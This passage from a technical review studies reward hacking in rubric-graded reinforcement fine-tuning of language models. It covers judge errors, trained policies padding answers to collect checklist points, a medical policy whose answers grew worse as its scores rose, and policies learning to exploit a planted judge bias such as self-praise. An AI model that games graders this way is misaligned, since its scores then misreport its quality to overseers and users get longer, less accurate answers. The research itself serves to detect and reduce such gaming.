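Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's reason for accepting it and the panel's reasons for rejecting it, and had the model describe the mistake in one sentence without mentioning the topic. They then used a smaller model to sort the sentences into types. The table's criteria are paraphrased from the paper, and its answers are invented.

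| Type of mistake | Share | Example criterion | Answer a judge might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | States that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | "Plasma volume rises during pregnancy." |
| Unstated content taken as stated | 34.6% | Advises the user to see a healthcare provider before acting | "Doctors often treat this with tablets." |
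| Match at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | Describes common features of venous dermatitis | A description of eczema in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types hardly changed between judges, between subjects or during training. A better judge therefore makes fewer of these mistakes but still needs to be checked for all three types.

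The boundaries between the types are rough. "Unstated content" includes cases in which an answer makes the required claim but omits a required reason or contrast, and these cases account for 16.6 percent of all wrong credits. Their criteria could just as well be called compound, which would raise that type's share to more than half. For example, a reply can mention the deadline without meeting the shop's criterion "gives the 30-day deadline as the reason". The percentages also don't show how risky each type of criterion is, which would require comparing them with how often each type appears in the rubrics.

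Criteria that require a number of items may be easier to check. Only about 3 percent of wrong credits came from accepting too few items, although criteria that require lists carried 17.9 percent of the weight in a sample of the medical rubrics. Matching an answer only by its general topic was much more common, accounting for 21.1 percent of wrong credits.

The second type is a problem because the shop may want to accept some unstated content, such as the implied refusal in the earlier example. If the judge credited that reply for "states that the shop cannot refund the money", a strict panel might call the credit wrong. The audit wouldn't show whether the judge was too lenient or the criterion was stricter than its author intended.

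### Telling the judge to be strict

The grading prompt for every judge already included the instruction "Only return true if all of the criteria are met." The most common mistake was still giving credit for compound criteria that were only partly met, so adding this instruction to a rubric is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

The prompt also let answers omit some items from lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". A customer using a similar prompt could accidentally make a requirement optional. For example, a reply might meet the criterion "explains the alternatives, including how to claim the credit" without explaining how to claim it.

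Peng and colleagues' audit suggests that splitting compound criteria won't remove the problem either. It covers 2,458 human-labeled verdicts on research reports and coding agents' work. They removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, yet one of the two main mistakes frontier judges made was still accepting partial evidence. A single requirement can still be partly met, for example when a report discusses the right comparison but leaves out a number.

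The other main mistake was adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain, such as particular wording or unrequested reasoning. This produces false negatives, which Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate doesn't include because it covers only credit the judge gave.

Peng and colleagues also tested a stricter prompt, which told judges to reject anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. On coding tasks, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on met and unmet criteria) by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points. On research reports, four of the six judges got worse. The coding test probably contained only about 30 unmet criteria, so a few verdicts could move these figures by several points. Still, the results provide no evidence that telling judges to be strict in general works for all of them.

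Mahmoud and colleagues graded all of an answer's criteria in one call, which might have caused some of the mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that judges were 7 to 12 points more accurate with a separate call for each criterion. But they built their test set from cases where judges disagreed when grading everything at once, which biases the comparison against that method. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate calls on the expert-graded medical answers, agreement changed by less than 1.5 points. The length of the material may matter more. In Peng and colleagues' tests, putting four or five criteria in one call had small, mixed effects on research reports but lowered every judge's accuracy on coding records, which were about seven times as long.

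### A well-applied rubric can still reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked whether the strong judge had produced a better policy. They compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts. A panel of three judge models using prompt-specific rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without those rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. These "rubric-free" judges still had a general scoring guide, which asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on five qualities and an overall score.

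| Quality | RubricHub: untrained | RubricHub: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The drop was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the rubric-free majority preferred the untrained model on about 57 percent of the prompts for which both kinds of judging produced a winner. Quality declined under both the weaker and the stronger judge, but more under the weaker one. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 under the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

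The general scoring guide favoured short answers in ways that may have enlarged the reversal. Judges using it had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Its anchors for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring their rate, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. Whether that is fair depends on the use, since a patient may well be worse off with six false statements than with two, however many true ones surround them.

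In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger reversal with the same base model and medical data but a different training judge. Their policy won only 10.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained model on RubricHub's medical questions and 22.1 percent on HealthBench. This makes it unlikely that the original result came from one unlucky training run. But Ryu and colleagues reused the rubric-free prompt, so their experiment doesn't show how much the reversal depends on that prompt.

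Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) added an expert-derived rubric to rewards for finding relevant documents, and two judges not used in training preferred the resulting answers. The gains were small, with one judge's score rising from 0.637 to 0.648, for example. The baseline was a model trained on the document rewards alone, not an untrained one.

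### Rewarding what is present and overlooking what is wrong

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. *Presence-based* criteria reward an answer for containing something, while *absence-based* criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement.

| The criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
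|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Good style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No content of a forbidden kind | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
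| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it might mislead, so a rubric can easily give too much weight to what an answer includes and too little to what it should leave out. The shop's weighted checklist does better, giving 5 of its 20 points for what a reply leaves out: 4 for promising nothing that the policy rules out and 1 for staying under 150 words. But it wouldn't penalise a reply that invents a delivery date or a phone number.

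Performance on the safety disclaimer criteria improved most, probably because a stock sentence can satisfy many of them. This fits the earlier argument that policies make up for hard criteria with easy ones. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A longer answer does contain more of what the rubric asks for, and few criteria deduct points for the other material, so scores can rise without the judge making a mistake.

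The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is weaker than it appears from the figures. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt, since hard prompts tend to have both lower scores and more errors. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Absence-based criteria showed no such link with length. But scores and length both rose during training, and any two quantities that both rise over eight checkpoints will be correlated. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to presence-based scores, so the extra errors appear to come mainly from making more claims.

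The HealthBench result is inconclusive. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1 percent of the weight on presence and 22.5 percent on absence, and the paper presents the smaller decline there as consistent with this. But the policy trained on RubricHub's rubrics, not HealthBench's, so HealthBench's balance couldn't have affected how it wrote. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation, that adding up criteria can cause a reversal even when the criteria stay the same.

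Ryu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that missing penalties matter, because they changed the reward. They kept the rubrics and added a measure of how many of an answer's sentences were both necessary and correct. The model trained on this reward won 68.0 percent of comparisons with the untrained one on RubricHub's medical questions and 74.1 percent on HealthBench. Some of that gain was expected, since the new measure rewards accuracy and conciseness, which judges are told to look for in the rubric-free prompt.

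## Training experiments on weights and the combining of criteria

The audit by Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies gave worse answers after training on a rubric, but it couldn't identify which part of the reward was responsible. That requires training several policies from the same model on the same criteria and changing only how the verdicts become a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which proposed ProRubric's grouped reward, reports the most thorough experiment of this kind.

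### One medical checklist, combined in several ways

The main runs trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical questions. Doubao-mini was the judge during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the finished policies. Each reward in the table below had three runs with different random seeds.

Both measures of quality come from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of consensus criteria for judging whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The policies were not trained on either set of criteria.

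Under the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that message. One of them requires the emergency referral to be concise enough not to distract the user from seeking care. Most of the decline in appropriateness came early; in a repeat of the runs with regular checkpoints, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

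The other runs changed the reward. One variant kept every criterion word for word but sorted the criteria into two to five groups. The judge gave each group a single verdict and was told that everything in the group must hold. Another variant gave the judge the whole list and asked for one score from 1 to 10. The full ProRubric method grouped the criteria, rewrote each group as a short description, and added a condition that makes the group fail.

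| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) | Gain from naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 | |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 | +7.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 | |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 | |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 | +3.0 |
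| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 | −0.3 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 | +1.4 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 | +2.2 |
| ProRubric, four grades per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 | +1.8 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 | −3.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. The worst run with grouping scored 31.9, higher than the best run trained on the sum (28.4), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, scoring 62.5 untrained, 29.5 after training on the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score.

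In all the successful variants, no original criterion earns reward on its own. Strictness doesn't seem to explain their success, since giving each ProRubric group one of four grades worked about as well as a yes/no verdict.

The last column of the table comes from the edit test described earlier, in which an answer names a relevant item without analysing it. Across the seven rewards tested, policies tended to end up with lower appropriateness when the reward gave more credit for naming. The rewards in the middle are too close together to rank, but the test separates the plain sum from the others without any training.

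Appropriateness fell below the untrained model's level under every reward. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss seen with the sum, and ProRubric and the overall score each recovered nearly 40 percent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to ProRubric's addition across groups.

That explanation is incomplete, because the overall score does not add scores across groups and still left appropriateness at 36.7. Merging everything into a single yes/no dimension left it at 36.9. Much of the remaining decline may come from the content of the criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues argued, or from a training judge that favours long answers.

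### Other explanations for the decline

Length alone doesn't account for the result. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. The policy trained on grouped criteria wrote much longer answers than these and scored higher. However, the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control doesn't show what would happen at the original length.

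The size of the decline depends on the evaluation judge. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but also scored the untrained model highest (33.7) and the policy trained on the sum lowest (14.4). The policies trained on the grouped criteria (22.4), the overall score (21.6) and ProRubric (20.3) were in between. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, scores fell by only 8.2 points under the sum and barely changed under the overall score (77.8, compared with 78.0 for the untrained model).

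DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge that scored the finished policies, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its balanced F1 score against physicians' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on the theme of complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. Doubao-mini was the training judge throughout, so these comparisons don't show whether a better training judge would have prevented the decline.

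A penalty for moving away from the original model helped only when it was strong. With the strongest penalty tested, the policy trained on the sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage, so it had learned little. ProRubric worked better with a moderate penalty, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. A customer willing to accept slightly lower appropriateness for some extra coverage might prefer that policy to any in the table.

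Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's sample answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and matched ProRubric on coverage. RubricHub had chosen each sample answer as the best of six by rubric score. Using a rubric to choose among a few existing answers therefore did no visible harm here, whereas training a policy to raise the score did. However, the sample answers may have been better than anything the small model could write, which could explain some of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by 12.0 points, while both the sum and ProRubric raised it by about seven.

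### Giving important criteria more weight

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing the weights of a checklist that gave too much credit for trivial items did not raise appropriateness, which was 25.3 with the new weights and 26.0 with the original ones. The paper tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, which made up 13.5 percent of the total. It set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and turned criteria about needless tests into small penalties. The judge still scored every criterion separately, and the reward was still a sum.

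One of RubricHub's rubrics shows why tripling the weights of critical criteria may not be enough. The rubric, for a user who reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and stating that the pain followed the accident, which the user has already said, earns 8. If the warning signs were worth 30 points, a policy could still omit them and make up the points by meeting about four ordinary criteria. If all of RubricHub's criteria had started with equal weights, tripling the critical ones and removing the others would have given the critical ones only about 38 percent of the available points.

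Giving a new criterion a heavier weight had a larger effect. Researchers added one criterion to every checklist for whether the response answers what the user asked, stays in scope and suits the user. Its weight was between a fifth and a half of the original criteria's combined weight. When the scores were summed, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as high as with grouping, and coverage didn't fall. Some of this gain was to be expected, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the consensus criteria. The training judge also applied the new criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the cases where the training judge had rejected the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and judged 52 percent of those rejections unwarranted.

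Both experiments started with unequally weighted criteria, so neither tests the shop's choice between its equal checklist and its weighted one. But they suggest that moving a few points from greetings to refund rules may not stop a trained model from offsetting a broken rule with points from other criteria.

The weights in a rubric may also differ from the weights that training effectively uses. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly tell whether each criterion is met, yet leave a wider gap between its met and unmet scores on some criteria than on others. Suppose the shop's judge returns a number between 0 and 1 for each criterion. It gives 0.9 to replies that offer store credit and 0.1 to those that don't, but 0.6 to replies that explain the deadline and 0.4 to those that don't. Even if the rubric weights both criteria equally, offering store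 credit adds four times as much reward as explaining the deadline.

The proposed remedy is to estimate typical low and high scores from the current group of answers and ignore score differences outside that range. Strict yes/no verdicts avoid the problem because every criterion is then scored either 0 or 1.

### Results outside medicine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared subjects by applying four general criteria to 200 prompts in each. The criteria are whether an answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how much training changed the model's score, and how much two kinds of addition to an answer raised the summed reward before training.

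| Subject | Score change: sum | Score change: ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The science results show the limits of the naming test. The science criteria ask for things like a derivation of a threshold energy, which a policy can't fake by mentioning a term, yet the score still fell. The policy was rewarded for adding correct material that nobody had asked for, and that material made its answers less focused.

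Whether the science answers became worse overall depends on which model judges them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, although it had marked that policy down for redundancy. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 comparisons and the trained policy in 15. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad answers to scholarly questions, the sum did slightly better than ProRubric, so customers who want exhaustive surveys may have less reason to avoid a sum.

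In dialogue, using an overall score or grouping the unchanged criteria recovered most of the decline, as did ProRubric. In science, neither change recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. Rewriting the science criteria one by one but still adding up their scores also recovered little. The way the reward combined the criteria was therefore only part of the problem in science.

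Writing improved under every reward, but the paper does not establish why. The rubrics also differed by subject. Those for science averaged 7.5 criteria per question and included penalties, while the others averaged 27 to 32 and had only positive criteria. Four subjects are too few to tell whether the task or the rubric made medicine so vulnerable.

### One overall score or many summed verdicts

Before ProRubric, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) compared two ways of combining criteria. The "explicit" form is the usual weighted sum of separate verdicts. In the "implicit" form, the judge reads all the criteria, labelled by importance, and returns one overall score. This removes the need to tune weights, but how much each criterion counts then depends on the judge.

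Scale AI's own summary, *Rubrics as Rewards*, reports that the implicit form was the best variant on a set of HealthBench questions, scoring 0.3194 compared with 0.2489 for a policy trained on a simple rating with no checklist. Both rewards were single scores, so the difference suggests that giving the judge a detailed checklist helps even when the judge doesn't return separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues' published abstract (2026) reports improvements over simple ratings of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. It also reports that rubrics made the results depend less on the size of the judge.

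These results don't show whether the answers became more useful. The HealthBench score is close to the measure that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls coverage, which also rose when the criteria scores were summed, while appropriateness collapsed.

The success of an overall score is compatible with CheckEval's gains from separate verdicts, because CheckEval's texts didn't come from policies trained to score well on those verdicts. Good answers tend to meet more criteria, so a sum of verdicts can rank ordinary answers well. The sum becomes a worse guide to quality once a policy has learned to meet the easiest criteria.

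The coarse score in these experiments also came from a judge that had read a detailed checklist, so it does not support the shop's use of a vague rating. The closest equivalent for the shop would be to show the judge all ten criteria and ask for one score that reflects their importance.

A rubric can be split into separate verdicts without simply adding them up. A customer could ask for ten verdicts and combine them with a formula that makes the important ones decisive. The ProRubric experiments didn't test this, because the judge decided whether a whole group of criteria held. Each group was therefore a compound criterion, and in the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues, wrong credit came most often from compound criteria that were only partly met. Separate verdicts with a strict formula might therefore do better than ProRubric, but they might also reject too many good answers, as the earlier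 arithmetic suggests.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that scoring several weighted criteria separately lets a policy learn from partial success, while a yes/no outcome or a single overall score does not. The ProRubric results support this for yes/no outcomes, since merging the criteria into one verdict often gave all the answers in a group the same reward, but not for a 1–10 score, which produced as much coverage as ProRubric and more than the sum.

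### How quickly policies find a planted bias

The weaknesses in these experiments came from ordinary judges and rubrics, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to a particular error. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judge gave an answer its normal rubric score, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The bonus works like a hidden checklist item unrelated to quality.

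They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The four features were specific words, friendly or well-wishing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They marked the start of exploitation at the step where the biased score was clearly higher than the normal one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

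They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps. Their *odds ratio* divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
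| HealthBench | Friendly phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

On both datasets, policies found a feature sooner when it was more common in successful answers. The policy probably produces such a feature more often as it learns the task, which gives it more chances to earn the bonus. In the shop's case, a sympathetic opening may be more dangerous than an obviously irrelevant phrase, because correct replies often contain one. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship. The remaining two runs used friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, and in these the policy didn't exploit the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare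 for the policy to discover in time.

Difficulty affected how quickly a feature spread after the policy discovered it. In most runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps, but the fixed format on VerInstruct spread much more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to use each feature, it succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts for the words, phrases and self-praise, but in only 66 percent for the format. This supports the argument that a policy will favour the easier of two equally rewarded criteria.

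Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 affected when exploitation began but not the order in which policies found the features. It had little effect on how fast the format spread once a policy had found it. Reducing the weight of a bad criterion may therefore delay exploitation without preventing it.

Policies trained with a planted bias sometimes still scored higher than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. Policies trained with the bonus for friendly phrases and the bonus for specific words improved much less, to 43.2 and 44.4. The policy trained with the bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three policies that exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored lower than the untrained model.

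### Scoring a random part of the checklist

If a criterion earns the same reward at every training step, a policy can rely on any shortcut that satisfies it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by leaving a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge still marks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

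Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the models on two benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench's hardest questions and ResearchQA. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The table gives the average scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 over steps 400 to 600.

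| Model size | Medicine: full list | 30% left out | 50% left out | Science: full list | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed each policy's best score. It mainly slowed the later decline, so a customer who can stop training at the right checkpoint would gain much less from it. Leaving out 60 percent of the medical criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 27.7, slightly below its score when trained on the full list.

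The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. Nearly every setting had only one run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50 percent dropout twice. The run in the table scored 26.2 and the other scored 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. That 3.1-point difference is as large as any medical gain in the table. In science, dropout helped at every model size and both dropout rates, by as much as 7.0 points.

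It is not clear why the method works. Suppose one of the shop's replies leads another by 5 points. If the training step leaves out each criterion with probability $f$, the lead's average is $5(1-f)$ and its variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2,$$

where the sum runs over the criteria responsible for the lead. With $f = 0.5$, the average lead is 2.5 points whether it comes from one 5-point criterion or from five 1-point criteria. The standard deviation is 2.5 points with the single criterion and 1.1 with the five. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for a reply that depends on one heavy criterion, but before GRPO's division it favours the same replies on average. As noise mostly averages out, this alone should slow exploitation rather than stop it. Yang and colleagues themselves present the variance argument as an intuition and not as an established mechanism.

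The same calculation suggests a risk for the shop. Its heaviest criterion, worth 5 points, requires replies to state that the shop can't refund the money. With 50 percent dropout, replies that fail this criterion would lose no points for it on about half of the training steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but didn't test this.

Removing criteria independently also works poorly when several are nearly the same. One RubricHub rubric, about the usual age for a childhood elbow injury, includes three versions of the point that the injury becomes rare after age five. If each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 percent of the time. *Block dropout* keeps or removes similarly worded criteria as a group, so all three would be removed half the time.

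Block dropout scored higher than ordinary 50 percent dropout in all six comparisons, which covered two subjects and three model sizes, by between 0.8 and 2.8 points. The largest difference came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policies, where Yang and colleagues compared the later of two runs for each method. Averaging both runs reduces that difference to about 0.9 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. POW3R keeps the human weights for evaluation, but during training it gives more weight to criteria that the current policy can learn from, which it identifies by how much the verdicts vary within a group of answers. On the medical questions, the average was 27.0 with POW3R and 28.2 with the unchanged weights. With POW3R, GPT-4o-mini also gave more credit that the stronger judge rejected.

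One possible reason is that verdicts also vary while a policy is learning to exploit a criterion, so the method may put more weight on the criteria the policy is exploiting. But the 1.2-point difference comes from single runs and is smaller than the gap between the two identical dropout runs. Yang and colleagues also left out the original method's smoothing over time, and its balancing between categories of criteria had no effect because RubricHub doesn't label the categories.

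## Guidance and case reports from fine-tuning services

The companies that sell reinforcement fine-tuning have presumably seen many customers' rubrics succeed and fail, but they have published little about it. They mostly offer advice, with a few worked examples and success figures. OpenAI's material is the most detailed.

### OpenAI's advice on grading prompts

OpenAI recommends very detailed grading prompts, with step-by-step instructions and many examples, but gives no measurements to support this. The experiments on wording suggest that the extra detail probably helps only where it adds information the judge couldn't infer.

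OpenAI also suggests showing the judge great, fair and poor answers. A fair example could help the judge score a reply that refuses the refund but offers nothing else, although mid-scale examples can pull other scores towards their own. A warm reply containing a forbidden promise would probably make a more useful poor example than a rude one, because the judge is more likely to misjudge it.

Another recommendation is to use a smooth score instead of pass or fail, so that small improvements earn some reward. This reduces the number of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. But the intermediate scores are easy to define badly, as in OpenAI's sample prompt, which gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for an answer that is "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "no refunds after day 30", the answer "no refunds after day 60" is somewhat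 similar and could earn 0.5, which is the sample's pass threshold. A correct paraphrase could also get 0.5, because it isn't an exact match.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Conversational Reasoning with the OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2025), three medical answers failed a yes/no criterion about asking the user for more information. GPT-5 then rescored them from 0 to 10, using the written explanations of why they had failed. The answer that asked one narrow question got 4.5. The other two got 2.5 and 1.0, although according to their explanations they asked nothing, and the scale reserved 0 for answers that met no part of the criterion. The 0-to-10 scores identified the best of the three answers but gave the other two different amounts of undeserved credit.

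The data supplier micro1 tells its rubric writers to make each criterion a single claim that is either true or false, and to give any number in it an explicit tolerance. This is compatible with the previous advice, despite appearing to be its opposite, because twenty equally weighted yes/no verdicts can produce 21 different totals without anyone having to define a 0.5. However, adding up the verdicts lets a policy make up for an important failure with easy points. Micro1's minimum of 20 criteria could make this worse, because the shop would have to add ten more, which would probably be minor. But micro1 also requires penalty criteria, which many of the rubrics in the training experiments lacked.

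OpenAI advises testing a grading prompt by collecting answers that experts have ranked and checking that the judge's scores put them in the same order. This suits GRPO, but the check finds false positives only if the set includes answers that the judge overrates. A judge that correctly orders a good, a mediocre and a bad reply from the untrained model might still prefer a friendly reply that makes a forbidden promise to a blunt refusal. OpenAI recommends adding edge cases as customers discover them, but people will learn of some exploits only after a policy has found them.

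The last check compares the judge's scores with expert grades after training. If a policy scores well with the judge but poorly with experts, it has probably exploited the judge. Of the checks OpenAI recommends, this one measures false positives most directly, but it requires a fair number of expert grades. If experts review 30 answers that the judge accepted and agree with the judge on all of them, the true share of wrong acceptances could still be nearly 10 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence).

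The experts also have to agree with one another. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends rewriting or splitting a task if two careful people often disagree about the answer. It also warns against unbalanced data. If nearly all of the shop's training messages came from customers past day 30, the policy could learn to refuse every refund, and even a perfect judge would rarely penalise this because refusal would usually be correct.

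### A medical rubric before and after an exploit

OpenAI's Cookbook, a public collection of worked examples, contains a rare published case of a policy exploiting a rubric on a commercial service. In *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI (2025) trained o4-mini on 100 medical questions and tested it on another 100. Each question had a short reference answer, such as "aspirin", and OpenAI prompted the model to respond with exactly one phrase.

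The first grader was a program that compared the words in the answer with those in the reference. The reward stalled, so OpenAI switched to GPT-4.1 as a judge, with a rubric that added up points:

- exact match: +0.15
- clinical synonym: +0.35
- same disease family: +0.35
- some shared wording: +0.15
- completely unrelated: −0.10

OpenAI used another model, o3, to check whether better answers scored higher, and revised the prompt until they did. In training, scores still rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points without any gain in clinical accuracy. The policy had learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. When the reference was "aspirin", for example, it specified a dose and added nitroglycerin.

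This is unsurprising given the rubric, because a longer answer has more chances to match the reference and no rule takes points away for extra content. The only penalty has no effect, because an unrelated answer earns no points and the score can't go below 0. The judge also received only the reference and the answer, so it couldn't check whether the answer kept to the one phrase the task allowed.

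In OpenAI's second rubric, the judge chooses one of six levels, which determines 90 percent of the score, and similarity in spelling determines the other 10 percent. The level is 1.00 for an exact concept or accepted synonym, 0.85 for a harmless difference in a modifier, 0.45 for the wrong subtype, 0.30 for a different disease in the same organ system, 0.10 for a partial overlap in mechanism, and 0 for an unrelated answer. The prompt includes seven worked examples. The table compares the scores for three of them with what the first rubric would give if a judge applied it literally.

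| Reference | Answer | First rubric | Second rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| valproate | valproic acid | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| beta-thalassemia major | beta-thalassemia minor | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| ulcerative colitis | Crohn disease | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The second rubric mainly raises the credit for correct answers and hardly lowers it for wrong ones, so the score gap between a correct synonym and a wrong subtype grows from 0.20 to 0.49. That should help a policy learn the right answer, but the policy can still earn about half the reward by naming the wrong form of a disease.

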